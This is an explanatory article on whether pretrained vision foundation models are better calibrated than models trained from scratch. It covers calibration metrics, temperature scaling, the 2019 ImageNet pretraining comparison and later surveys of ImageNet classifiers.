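# Whether pretrained vision foundation models give better-calibrated uncertainty than task-specific training

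## What calibrated uncertainty means and how pretraining is compared with task-specific training

An image classifier returns a label and a number between 0 and 1 that users read as its confidence in that label. The classifier is calibrated if this number matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the predictions it makes with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. A vision foundation model is a neural network that has learned from a large, broad collection of images before anyone adapts it to a particular task, such as grading retinal photographs or outlining pedestrians. Task-specific training starts from random weights and uses only the task's own labelled images. Foundation models tend to be more accurate. Whether they are also better calibrated, especially on images unlike the training data, is a separate question that is harder to test.

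Calibrated uncertainty matters in practice wherever software hands a decision over to a person. *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes an example from breast screening. Dutch researchers ran an AI system on 41,469 past exams from Utrecht, using half the data to set thresholds and the other half to test them. For each exam, the system estimated the probability of malignancy and how uncertain that probability was. If the uncertainty was low, the system's decision stood; otherwise two radiologists read the exam as usual. The system decided 38% of exams alone, and the overall rates of recall and cancer detection were close to those of ordinary double reading (23.6 against 23.9 recalls and 6.6 against 6.7 cancers per 1,000 exams). Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, several of whom worked for the Berlin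 company Vara, had already proposed dividing the work this way in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (2022).

Handing uncertain exams to a radiologist protects patients only to the extent that the uncertainty estimate is reliable. In one Utrecht exam, the system missed a cancer and its uncertainty was low, so no radiologist would have looked at the exam under this scheme. This is a single case from the screening programme that also supplied the thresholds. A new scanner or a different population could raise the error rate without changing the system's confidence.

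### Pretraining, fine-tuning and linear probes

A recognition network has an encoder, which turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and a head, which turns the features into one score per class. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In task-specific training, both parts start from random weights. With a foundation model, the encoder is already trained, and the user can either fine-tune it, which means training some or all of its weights further on the target task together with a new head, or use a linear probe. A linear probe freezes the encoder and trains only the weights $W$ and $b$ of one linear layer on top, which gives the probabilities $\text{softmax}(Wz+b)$ for features $z$.

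How a pretrained model is adapted can matter more than the pretraining itself, and can determine whether the model does better or worse than one trained from scratch. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained a large vision transformer (a network that cuts the image into patches and processes them as a sequence) on ImageNet, a set of 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Trained from random weights, with a recipe that needed strong regularisation to work well, the network reached 82.5% accuracy. With pretraining and fine-tuning it reached 84.9%, but a linear probe, which trains only a linear classifier on top of the frozen pretrained weights, reached only 73.5%.

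Pretraining methods differ in their objective, which is the task the network learns during pretraining. The oldest objective is classification with human labels, usually from ImageNet. The target task then has the same form as the pretraining task, and the user replaces the old head with a new one.

Image-text matching uses captions from the web instead of labels. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced the best-known example, CLIP, which learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) explains that, in each batch of $N$ pairs, an image encoder and a text encoder learn to raise the similarity of the $N$ true pairs and lower that of the $N^2-N$ mismatched ones. CLIP can then classify "zero-shot", with no training on the task, by comparing an image with a written description of each class.

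Self-distillation needs only images. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) feeds different crops of an image to two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, and trains the student to match the teacher. The loss is $-\sum p_t \log p_s$, where $p_t$ and $p_s$ are the output distributions of the teacher and student. The teacher is a running average of the student's earlier versions. A second loss term trains the student to match the teacher's output at image patches hidden from the student. The team selected the 142 million training images from 1.2 billion web images for their resemblance to curated datasets such as ImageNet.

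He and colleagues used masked reconstruction, which removes most of the image (75% of the patches in their standard setting) and trains the network to fill in the missing pixels. They suggest that the last layers specialise in reconstruction at the expense of recognition. This would explain the weak linear-probe results, because linear probing, unlike fine-tuning, cannot change those layers.

A DINOv2 or masked-reconstruction encoder doesn't produce class probabilities until someone trains a classification head for it. A study therefore measures the calibration of the encoder, the head and the adaptation method together.

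### Calibration and its measures

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, at every confidence level $c$ between 0 and 1, its chance of being right is exactly $c$:

$$\Pr(\text{correct}\mid\text{confidence}=c)=c.$$

The confidence is normally the largest softmax probability. A finite test set cannot settle whether this holds, because hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. The usual workaround sorts the $n$ predictions into bins $B_1,\dots,B_M$ of similar confidence and compares each bin's average confidence, $\text{conf}(B_m)$, with its accuracy, $\text{acc}(B_m)$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the weighted average of the gaps:

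$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Since ECE drops the sign, it does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of satellite-image models, therefore also report the signed gap,

$$\text{signed gap}=\overline{\text{conf}}-\overline{\text{acc}},$$

the mean confidence minus the mean accuracy over the whole test set. A positive value means overconfidence.

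Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions. It assigns confidence 0.95 to 600 of them, and 540 of those are correct, an accuracy of 0.90. It assigns 0.70 to the other 400, and 300 are correct, an accuracy of 0.75. The first group is overconfident by 0.05 and the second underconfident by 0.05, so

$$\text{ECE}=0.6\times 0.05+0.4\times 0.05=0.05.$$

The mean confidence is $0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.70=0.85$ and the overall accuracy is 0.84. The signed gap is only 0.01 because the two errors nearly cancel. A small signed gap is therefore weak evidence of good calibration, though a large one shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident on average.

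The same cancellation can happen inside a bin. If all 1,000 predictions were in a single bin, this model's ECE would also be 0.01. Guo and colleagues and Lehmann and colleagues both use 15 bins of equal width, but other studies use different binning schemes. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn that the binning scheme affects ECE and makes it sensitive to small test sets. Differences in ECE of a few thousandths between two papers are therefore probably not meaningful.

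A worse problem is that a useless model can have a perfect ECE. A ten-class classifier that is right 15% of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.15 to every prediction has an ECE of zero, because all its predictions fall in one bin where confidence and accuracy are both 0.15. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) make the general point in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a model that returns the base rates of the classes for every input is perfectly calibrated but uninformative.

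Two other scores avoid this trap because they reward probability placed on the true label, image by image. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth,

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\hat{p}_k(x_i)-\mathbf{1}[y_i=k]\bigr)^2,$$

for $N$ images and $K$ classes, where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[y_i=k]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. It runs from 0 to 2, lower being better. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) looks only at $q_i$, the probability that the model gave to the true class of image $i$:

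$$\text{NLL}=-\frac{\log q_1+\log q_2+\dots+\log q_N}{N}.$$

If the 15% classifier spreads the remaining 0.85 probability evenly over the other nine classes, and its errors are also spread evenly across them, its Brier score is about 0.897. A uniform guess of 0.10 per class scores 0.900, so the Brier score correctly reflects that the classifier is barely better than guessing.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. NLL penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. An image whose true class received probability 0.0001 adds 9.2 to the NLL sum, and the penalty has no upper limit, whereas no single image can add more than 2 to the Brier sum. A few confident mistakes can therefore dominate an NLL comparison.

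Both scores mix calibration with accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues give the standard decomposition of the Brier score as uncertainty minus resolution plus reliability. Only the reliability term measures calibration. Resolution measures how far the predictions move away from the base rates in an informative way, and a better Brier score can come entirely from this term. Readers also need to check whether a reported Brier score has been divided by the number of classes. The formula Ovadia and colleagues give includes this division, which would cap the score at 0.002 on ImageNet, but the values in their ImageNet tables are around 0.7 and so evidently were not divided.

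### Ranking errors and noticing unknown objects

A handover scheme like the Utrecht one sends the least certain cases to people, and it works if the errors are among them. The order of the confidence values therefore matters more than the values themselves. Error ranking is how well confidence ranks correct predictions above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than random ordering.

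Calibration can improve or worsen without any change in how well confidence ranks correct predictions above errors. The model with 1,000 predictions has an AUROC of about 0.63. Changing its two confidence levels from 0.95 and 0.70 to 0.90 and 0.75 lowers the ECE to zero, while changing them to 0.51 and 0.50 raises it to 0.33. The AUROC stays the same in both cases because the order of the predictions does not change. A calibrated model may also have no ranking ability. If the model gave every prediction a confidence of 0.84, its overall accuracy, its ECE would be zero but its AUROC would fall to 0.5.

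A risk-coverage curve shows how well confidence ranks errors, in terms useful to someone deploying the model. It plots the error rate among the predictions kept (the risk) against the fraction kept (the coverage), with the least confident predictions dropped first. The example model has an error rate of 16% at full coverage and 10% on its most confident 60% of predictions. Lehmann and colleagues report accuracy at 90% coverage and the excess area under the risk-coverage curve, which is the area beyond that of a perfect ordering of the same errors. Papers on medical images also use AUROC to measure diagnostic skill, meaning how well a model separates diseased from healthy cases. The Utrecht figures of 0.96 for certain exams and 0.87 for uncertain ones are of this kind.

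Unknown-object detection is a different task again. The test images show classes that were absent from training, and low confidence is meant to flag them. A softmax classifier has to distribute its probability over the classes it was trained on, so a network trained on ten digits will wrongly label a letter as some digit. Calibration describes averages over images with valid labels, so it doesn't constrain the network's confidence on other images. For such images, Ovadia and colleagues therefore plot the confidence of the predictions and their entropy, a measure of how widely the probability spreads over the classes. When they gave digit classifiers images from a separate dataset with no digits in it, most of the methods they tested returned high confidence. Studies usually summarise how well a model detects unknown images with an AUROC too, which here measures how well its scores separate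 known from unknown images instead of right from wrong answers.

A class that counts as "unknown" because it is missing from the task's labelled data may still have appeared many times in a foundation model's pretraining data, with a caption or no label. DINOv2's pretraining data, for instance, includes images similar to those in ImageNet-22k, a much larger version of ImageNet. A good detection score might therefore reflect prior exposure to the "unknown" objects.

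### Confidence in segmentation

A segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, pedestrian or sky, to every pixel. Researchers usually measure its accuracy by mean intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes. Pixel-level ECE applies the formula above, treating each pixel as one prediction. Lehmann and colleagues report both metrics.

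A model can have a low pixel-level ECE even when its confidence is badly wrong on the objects a driving system most needs to see, because large, easy surfaces supply most of the pixels. If pedestrians fill 1% of the pixels in a street scene and the model is overconfident by 0.40 on all of them, they add at most 0.004 to the ECE, too little to notice. Neighbouring pixels also tend to be right or wrong together, so a million pixels from one photograph provide far less evidence than a million separate images would.

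### Two early findings: overconfidence, and its growth under shift

In 2005 Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were well calibrated on two-class problems. Twelve years later Guo and colleagues found that this no longer held. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, an older five-layer network had an ECE of 4.85%, while a modern 110-layer residual network was more accurate but had an ECE of 16.53%. Most networks they tested had an ECE between 4% and 10%. Calibration worsened with more layers, wider layers, batch normalisation (a technique that stabilises training) and weaker weight decay (a penalty on large weights), though they did not claim that these factors caused the miscalibration.

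They suggested that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, training keeps raising its confidence because this still lowers the training loss. Late in one run, test error fell from 29% to 27%, but test NLL got worse because the network's probabilities had become more distorted.

The remedy they recommended is temperature scaling. It divides the raw scores $\mathbf{z}$ by a single number $T$ before the softmax,

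$$\hat{q}=\max_k\ \text{softmax}(\mathbf{z}/T)^{(k)},$$

and chooses $T$ to minimise the NLL on held-out data. With scores of 4, 2 and 0, for example, the top probability is 0.87 at $T=1$ and 0.67 at $T=2$. The top class remains the top class, so accuracy is unaffected. In the study the ECE of the 110-layer network fell from 16.53% to 1.26%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.48% to 1.86%. Other corrections exist, and conformal prediction even replaces the single confidence with a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate, but temperature scaling is the standard baseline.

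Temperature scaling has only one parameter, $T$, so it moves every confidence in the same direction, down when $T$ is raised and up when it is lowered. It therefore can't fix the model with 1,000 predictions, which is overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other. It also does little to improve error ranking, and the held-out data used to fit $T$ has to resemble the data the model will be used on.

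Ovadia and colleagues tested that last condition by training residual networks on CIFAR-10 (the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100) and ImageNet, fitting the temperature on clean images, and testing on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths each. In this kind of distribution shift, the images change but the classes stay the same. Accuracy and calibration both got worse for every method tested as the distortion grew. The figures below give the ECE on distorted ImageNet images.

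| Method | Median ECE | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Temperature scaling still helped here, but much less than on clean data, and on a separate set of advertising data it made calibration under shift worse. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks worked best under shift but took ten times the computation. Good calibration on ordinary test data did not usually carry over to shifted data, so a study of foundation models that reports only clean-data ECE leaves the safety question mostly unanswered.

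Neither paper was designed to test the effect of pretraining. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned two networks from ImageNet weights, one for bird species and one for car models, and these had ECEs of 9.19% and 4.3% before correction. Pretraining evidently does not guarantee good calibration, but without results for the same networks trained from random weights, we cannot tell whether it improved calibration.

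### Which comparison, and what else changed

The most direct test trains the same architecture on the same task twice, once from random weights and once from pretrained ones. Roschewitz and colleagues are among those who do this. Other studies have no random-weight baseline and compare more pretraining with less, for instance a network that saw hundreds of millions of images with one that saw ImageNet. These studies can show whether extra data helps, but not whether pretraining helps at all, because both models are pretrained. Comparisons of pretraining objectives, such as CLIP against DINOv2, are seldom clean, since those two models also learned from different images. Lehmann and colleagues test whether specialist data beats general data by comparing encoders trained on satellite images with encoders trained on everyday photographs. These are different questions, and a sound answer to one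 can be weak evidence about the others.

The comparisons share several confounders, and accuracy is the hardest to control for. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so the average confidence of a model with 98% accuracy can exceed its accuracy by at most 0.02. Guo and colleagues found a similar effect on a dataset of house numbers, where a network with an error rate of 1.98% had an ECE of 0.44%, about the same ratio of ECE to error as on their harder datasets. If pretraining raises accuracy, ECE may fall for that reason alone, and the Brier score and NLL will almost certainly improve. Users benefit from these gains, but the gains don't show that the model's confidence has become a better guide to when it is wrong.

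Architecture and size also need to be accounted for, because Guo and colleagues found that depth, width and normalisation affect calibration. Foundation models are mostly large transformers (the largest DINOv2 model has 1.1 billion parameters), while the baselines are often small convolutional networks, an older design that scans the image with small filters. Roschewitz and colleagues average over six architectures trained from scratch and a different group of pretrained encoders. As a check, they also train one vision transformer architecture from both random and DINOv2 weights. Few other studies separate size from pretraining so directly.

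Confidence also depends on the training recipe, including weight decay, label smoothing (which replaces the hard targets 0 and 1 with softer ones) and when training stops. In the comparison by He and colleagues, fine-tuning ran for 50 passes over the data and training from scratch ran for 200. If confidence inflates late in training, as Guo and colleagues observed, a fine-tuned model could look better calibrated simply because it trained for less time on the task. Lehmann and colleagues partly address this by fitting the same kind of linear probe to all 16 of their encoders and choosing its regularisation for accuracy alone. Their absolute ECE values still depend on the probe, but the differences between encoders do not come from using different types of head.

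*Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) mainly studies models' calibration without any correction, but it also examines them after temperature scaling, because a general tendency towards over- or underconfidence can hide underlying trends. If a pretrained model's advantage disappears once each model has its own fitted temperature, then pretraining, or the training recipe that came with it, changed little more than the overall scale of the scores.

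## The 2019 comparison of ImageNet pretraining with training from scratch

The first direct test of whether pretraining improves calibration grew out of a dispute about accuracy. In 2018 most computer vision teams started from ImageNet weights by default. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested whether this was necessary. They trained a standard object detector on COCO, a set of about 118,000 photographs with outlined objects, once from ImageNet weights and once from random weights. After 180,000 training steps, a typical length at the time, the pretrained detector had an average precision (a score out of 100 for finding and locating objects) of 40.3, against 36.8 for the one trained from scratch. After 540,000 steps the detector trained from scratch had caught up, scoring 41.3 against 41.1.

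Detectors trained with and without pretraining also scored about the same when the team used only 10,000 COCO images, at 26.0 and 25.9 respectively. With 1,000 images, the pretrained detector scored 9.9, while the one trained from scratch scored 3.5, or 5.4 after the team retuned its settings. He and colleagues concluded that ImageNet pretraining mainly speeds up training and does not necessarily reduce overfitting unless the target dataset is very small.

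That conclusion has held up for pretraining on labels, but not for every pretraining objective. *Benchmarking Detection Transfer Learning with Vision Transformers* (Li, Xie, He and colleagues, 2021) repeated the COCO comparison on newer networks. The larger model scored 50.7 when trained from random weights, 49.3 after pretraining on ImageNet labels, and 53.3 after pretraining by masked reconstruction of the same ImageNet images.

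None of this concerned the model's confidence. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) accepted that pretraining might not change accuracy, but argued that it does reduce overfitting, which becomes visible when calibration is measured as well. This is plausible, since Guo and colleagues had already seen a network's predicted probabilities get worse while its test error was still falling. Hendrycks and colleagues also cover wrong labels, unbalanced classes and images altered to fool the network, but the relevant experiments here are on calibration and detecting unknown objects.

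### Networks, data and training recipes

All the networks in these experiments were 40-2 Wide ResNets, residual networks with 40 layers, each twice the usual width. For the pretrained versions, the team first trained on Downsampled ImageNet, which has the usual 1,000 classes, but its photographs are shrunk to 32×32 pixels (64×64 for one of the target tasks). The team then fine-tuned the whole network on the target task. The targets were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with 50,000 training images each, and Tiny ImageNet, with 100,000 training images from 200 of the ImageNet classes.

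The overlap between pretraining and target data differs by dataset. The team removed Tiny ImageNet's 200 classes from the pretraining data. They normally removed nothing for the CIFAR datasets, although they list 153 ImageNet classes, many of them dog breeds, that are related to CIFAR-10's ten classes.

The two groups of networks were also trained differently. Pretraining took 100 passes over ImageNet, and fine-tuning at a low learning rate then took 10 passes over the CIFAR data or 20 over Tiny ImageNet. The networks without pretraining were trained for 100 passes over the target data with dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit overfitting.

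The main measure was the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error,

$$\text{RMS}=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_C\Bigl[\bigl(\Pr(\text{correct}\mid C=c)-c\bigr)^2\Bigr]},$$

where $C$ is the model's confidence. Because it squares the gaps before averaging, a few large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. The second measure, the mean absolute (MAD) error, has the same form as ECE. Both use adaptive bins with a fixed number of predictions, here 100, in place of bins of equal width.

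### Calibration at least twice as good on ordinary test images

| Measure and starting weights | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMS error, from scratch | 6.4% | 13.3% | 8.5% |
| RMS error, pretrained | 2.9% | 3.6% | 4.2% |
| MAD error, from scratch | 2.9% | 10.3% | 7.0% |
| MAD error, pretrained | 1.2% | 2.5% | 2.9% |

Pretraining at least halved both errors on every dataset, and it cut the MAD error on CIFAR-100 to a quarter. The improvement did not require ImageNet. Pretraining on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, gave an RMS error of 3.1% on CIFAR-10, nearly the same as pretraining on ImageNet.

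The pretrained figures are close to the lowest this measure can give. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% sure of every prediction. In a bin of 100 predictions, its accuracy will typically differ from 90% by about 3 points by chance, so its RMS error will be about 3%. At 80% confidence, it will be about 4%. Much of the error left after pretraining, perhaps most of it on the two harder datasets, is therefore probably sampling noise. The true improvement may be larger than the table shows, but differences among the pretrained networks, such as 2.9% against 3.1%, mean very little.

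Temperature scaling reduced the pretrained Tiny ImageNet network's RMS error a little further, from 4.15% to 3.55%. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as a sign that the two methods complement each other. They give no corresponding figure for the network trained from scratch, which would be the most useful comparison. Temperature scaling alone had removed most of the calibration error of the CIFAR-100 network that Guo and colleagues tested. If it did the same here, most of the gap in the table would disappear, and pretraining would be a substitute for a correction that takes very little computation. Hendrycks and colleagues object that temperature scaling is computationally demanding and needs extra data. It does need held-out data (they set aside 10% of the training set), but it takes far less computation than 100 passes over ImageNet, unless someone else has already done the pretraining.

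### Unknown-object detection: a gain that depends on the test images

For unknown-object detection, the team used the largest softmax probability as the score and tested each network against eight kinds of unfamiliar input. Two were random noise (Gaussian and Rademacher), one was synthetic blobs, and the rest were real images, including textures, house numbers and scenes. Averaged over all eight, the AUROC rose with pretraining on every dataset. The last two columns below give averages recalculated from the paper's detailed results without the two kinds of noise.

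| Target dataset | AUROC, from scratch | AUROC, pretrained | Without noise, from scratch | Without noise, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5 | 94.5 | 89.7 | 93.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.4 | 83.1 | 75.7 | 78.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 71.8 | 73.9 | 75.7 | 74.8 |

Most of the large gain on CIFAR-100 comes from detecting noise. The network trained from scratch did no better than chance at telling Gaussian noise from real photographs (an AUROC of 48.8), whereas the pretrained one nearly always succeeded (96.5). AUROC rose only from 74.1 to 74.6 on scenes from Places365, and fell from 75.5 to 75.3 on CIFAR-10 images. For Tiny ImageNet, pretraining made detection slightly worse on both sets of scenes and on unfamiliar ImageNet classes, and clearly worse on blobs. Only CIFAR-10 shows a gain on all eight test sets. The overall averages overstate the practical benefit of pretraining, because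 a deployed camera is more likely to meet an unfamiliar object than pure noise.

The paper also reports the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which depends on how rare the unknown images are. Pretraining raised it from 63.4 to 73.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 29.7 to 52.7 on CIFAR-100, but only from 30.8 to 31.0 on Tiny ImageNet. The scores look low partly because the test uses one unknown image for every five known ones, so random ordering would score about 17.

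Training classifiers specifically to detect unfamiliar inputs worked better than pretraining. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) fine-tuned classifiers to give spread-out probabilities on a large set of unrelated images. On a similar range of unfamiliar inputs, these classifiers reached average AUROCs of 97.8 on CIFAR-10, 87.9 on CIFAR-100 and 92.2 on Tiny ImageNet. The two papers are only roughly comparable, but the Tiny ImageNet result is 18 points higher than with pretraining. Pretraining on many other images evidently helps detection much less than training a classifier to be unsure about them.

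### Accuracy and training length as rival explanations

The calibration gain is larger and more consistent than the detection gain, so its cause matters more. A difference in accuracy is the obvious possible cause, but the paper gives no accuracies for the networks in its calibration table. Its evidence that pretraining leaves accuracy unchanged comes from networks trained on images altered to fool them. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, those networks were 87.3% accurate when trained from scratch and 87.1% accurate with pretraining. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 59.1% and 59.2%.

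Elsewhere in the same paper, pretrained networks had much lower error rates than networks trained from scratch. When the team made some classes rarer than others, 40-2 networks trained from scratch had an error rate of 15.8% on CIFAR-10 even at the mildest imbalance, against 7.2% with pretraining. On CIFAR-100 the rates were 47.0% and 33.5%. Removing examples to create the imbalance also shrinks the training set, which favours pretraining, so the gap on the full datasets was probably smaller.

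Other work suggests that the accuracy gain from pretraining was not zero. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* tested detection and related tasks that depend on locating objects, so the tie it found between pretraining and training from scratch may not apply to classification. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) compared fine-tuning with training from random weights for 192 combinations of dataset and classifier. Fine-tuning was more accurate in 189, although on some datasets its advantage shrank quickly as training data grew. *Rethinking Two Consensuses of the Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that pretraining raised the accuracy of a 50-layer residual network from 84.9% to 90.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 54.6% to 66.3% on CIFAR-100. Its networks trained from scratch were weak, however. In another of their experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues report 96.0% and 81.0%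 on these datasets for ordinary training from scratch.

By a rough calculation, higher accuracy alone seems unable to explain the fourfold drop in calibration error on CIFAR-100. If calibration error shrank in proportion to the error rate, pretraining would have had to cut mistakes fourfold, but even in the most unbalanced CIFAR-100 experiment it cut them by a factor of only 1.8. Accuracy might explain the CIFAR-10 result, because pretraining cut mistakes there by a factor of between two and three in the unbalanced experiments, about as much as it cut calibration error on the full dataset.

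Training length is harder to rule out as an explanation. The fine-tuned CIFAR networks were trained on each target image 10 times, and the networks trained from scratch 100 times. In *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022) followed a vision transformer as it learned, without pretraining, to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 small synthetic images. Early in training, it was wrong on more than 20% of test images, but its ECE was below 0.05. Later, its test error kept falling while its test ECE rose almost to the error rate, because the network had memorised its training images and assigned nearly full confidence to all its predictions.

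Across several architectures, the difference in calibration between training and test images stayed smaller than the difference in error. Since the networks were nearly always well calibrated on their training images, a small gap between training and test error implied good calibration on new images.

The pretrained network may be better calibrated only because ten gentle passes leave it too little time to memorise the target data. An experiment could check this by also fine-tuning for 100 passes, or by comparing the two networks at the same training error. Without such a check, the 2019 result supports the recipe of pretraining followed by brief fine-tuning more firmly than it supports any claim about the pretrained weights themselves. The recipe is still useful because a pretrained network can be accurate after a few passes, whereas a network trained from random weights and stopped early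 is well calibrated but inaccurate.

### Familiar images and no test under shift

CIFAR-10 consists of animals and vehicles, which also make up much of ImageNet, so some of the benefit might come from pretraining on the target classes. Hendrycks and colleagues checked this for their robustness experiments by removing the 153 related classes from the pretraining data. This did not worsen the result with wrong training labels, and it raised the error rate by only 2.1 points with unbalanced classes. They report no such check for calibration. Tiny ImageNet is better evidence there, because its classes were absent from pretraining and the RMS error still halved. However, its photographs come from the same collection as the pretraining images.

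Results on images that look nothing like ImageNet are less favourable to pretraining. *Understanding Calibration of Deep Neural Networks for Medical Image Classification* (Sambyal, Niyaz and colleagues, 2023) compared training from ImageNet weights with training from random ones on retinal photographs, using three residual networks and between 500 and 10,000 training images. Pretraining generally improved the Brier score, but its effect on ECE was mixed. Networks trained from random weights were sometimes slightly better calibrated, though much less accurate. One would expect this if pretraining had mainly improved accuracy, and it makes the halving in the 2019 table seem less likely to be a general rule.

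The calibration figures in that table also come only from ordinary test images. Hendrycks and colleagues did not measure calibration on blurred, noisy or otherwise shifted images of the target classes. Ovadia and colleagues found that good calibration tends to deteriorate under such shifts.

The closest available evidence is a weak source, a set of student slides by Liu and Wang (2019) titled *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*. They reproduced the experiments and also measured calibration with unknown images included. Their results on ordinary test images match the published CIFAR figures to every printed digit, which is closer than retraining normally gives, so this is probably not a fully independent replication. Across the six kinds of unknown image they tried, pretraining reduced the average RMS calibration error from 25.0% to 9.8% on CIFAR-100, but only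 from 28.0% to 24.8% on CIFAR-10. The pretrained CIFAR-10 network had a calibration error of 2.9% on familiar images but was badly overconfident when unfamiliar ones were included. These figures concern unknown classes, not distribution shift.

The 2019 comparison was small and tested an older kind of network. Its pretrained networks had learned only to predict labels, from ImageNet images at a fraction of normal resolution, and from fewer than a hundredth as many images as DINOv2. Roschewitz and colleagues later compared pretrained and random starting weights again, using modern encoders on eight tasks with real dataset shifts.

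## Calibration surveys of ready-made ImageNet classifiers

Training the same network with and without pretraining, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, takes a great deal of compute when the pretraining set holds hundreds of millions of images. A survey takes less because researchers download classifiers that other teams have already trained for ImageNet and run them all on the same test images. Two large surveys of this kind cover models from roughly 2012 to 2022. Their results contradicted the view, which goes back to Guo and colleagues, that larger and more accurate networks are generally worse calibrated. Neither survey found that pretraining on more data reliably improved calibration. These results describe models of that period, and *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) later found some heavily pretrained models to be underconfident.

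### The newest models of 2021 were among the best calibrated

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues at Google measured the calibration of 180 models from 16 families and focused on seven families. Models in a family share a basic design and differ mainly in size. BiT (Big Transfer) models are convolutional residual networks, ViT is the vision transformer, and MLP-Mixer uses only fully connected layers. All three were pretrained on large labelled datasets and then fine-tuned. ResNeXt-WSL was pretrained to predict hashtags on social media images, SimCLR was pretrained on images without labels, and AlexNet dates from 2012. Every model finished its training on ImageNet except CLIP, which classified images zero-shot.

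One of the 79 test sets consists of ordinary ImageNet images. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected in the same way, ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because they are hard for a standard residual network. The other 75 sets are from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 distortions at five strengths each. Minderer and colleagues set aside 10,000 ordinary images to fit a temperature for each model and computed ECE with 100 bins holding equal numbers of predictions.

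On ordinary images, ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT were both more accurate and better calibrated than AlexNet and the networks from 2017. CLIP was also well calibrated for its accuracy. ViT, MLP-Mixer and BiT overlapped in calibration before temperature scaling. After scaling, ViT and MLP-Mixer had lower ECE than BiT at the same accuracy, and BiT had lower ECE than SimCLR and ResNeXt-WSL. ResNeXt-WSL had learned from billions of hashtags, so a huge pretraining set did not guarantee good calibration.

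### Separating size, pretraining data and architecture

ViT and MLP-Mixer might have been well calibrated because they were large, were trained on a lot of data, or had a better design. In nearly every family, larger models had slightly higher ECE and clearly lower error rates. Between a small ViT and the largest one, the error rate fell from 19.4% to 11.8%, while ECE rose from 1.0% to 1.7%. On a plot of ECE against error rate, each family follows its own curve. Changing the size of a BiT model moves it along the BiT curve but never onto the better ViT curve, so size alone cannot explain the gap between them.

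To test how the amount of pretraining affects calibration, Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on three labelled datasets: ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k, and Google's JFT-300. All the models were then fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives the ECE of a small and a larger model after temperature scaling.

| Pretraining dataset | Images | ECE, BiT-R50x1 | ECE, BiT-R101x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
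| ImageNet | 1.3 million | 1.85% | 2.72% |
| ImageNet-21k | 12.8 million | 1.82% | 3.11% |
| JFT-300 | 300 million | 1.85% | 2.36% |

More data made the models more accurate, but ECE hardly changed for the small model and showed no consistent trend for the larger one. BiT's ECE stayed between those of SimCLR and ViT regardless of the dataset it was trained on.

The models that saw more data had also trained for longer, so a further experiment varied the two separately. With the number of training steps fixed, going from 1 million to 13 million pretraining images had no consistent effect on ECE. With the data fixed, training about ten times longer cut the larger model's error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE from 1.9% to 2.8%. Longer pretraining thus moved BiT along the same curve of ECE against error rate as increasing the model's size did.

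Neither size nor the amount of pretraining accounts for the difference in calibration between BiT and ViT models, so it must have another cause. Minderer and colleagues suggest architecture, particularly the spatial assumptions built into convolutions. They offer this as speculation, which is appropriate because training recipes and pretraining objectives also differ between the families.

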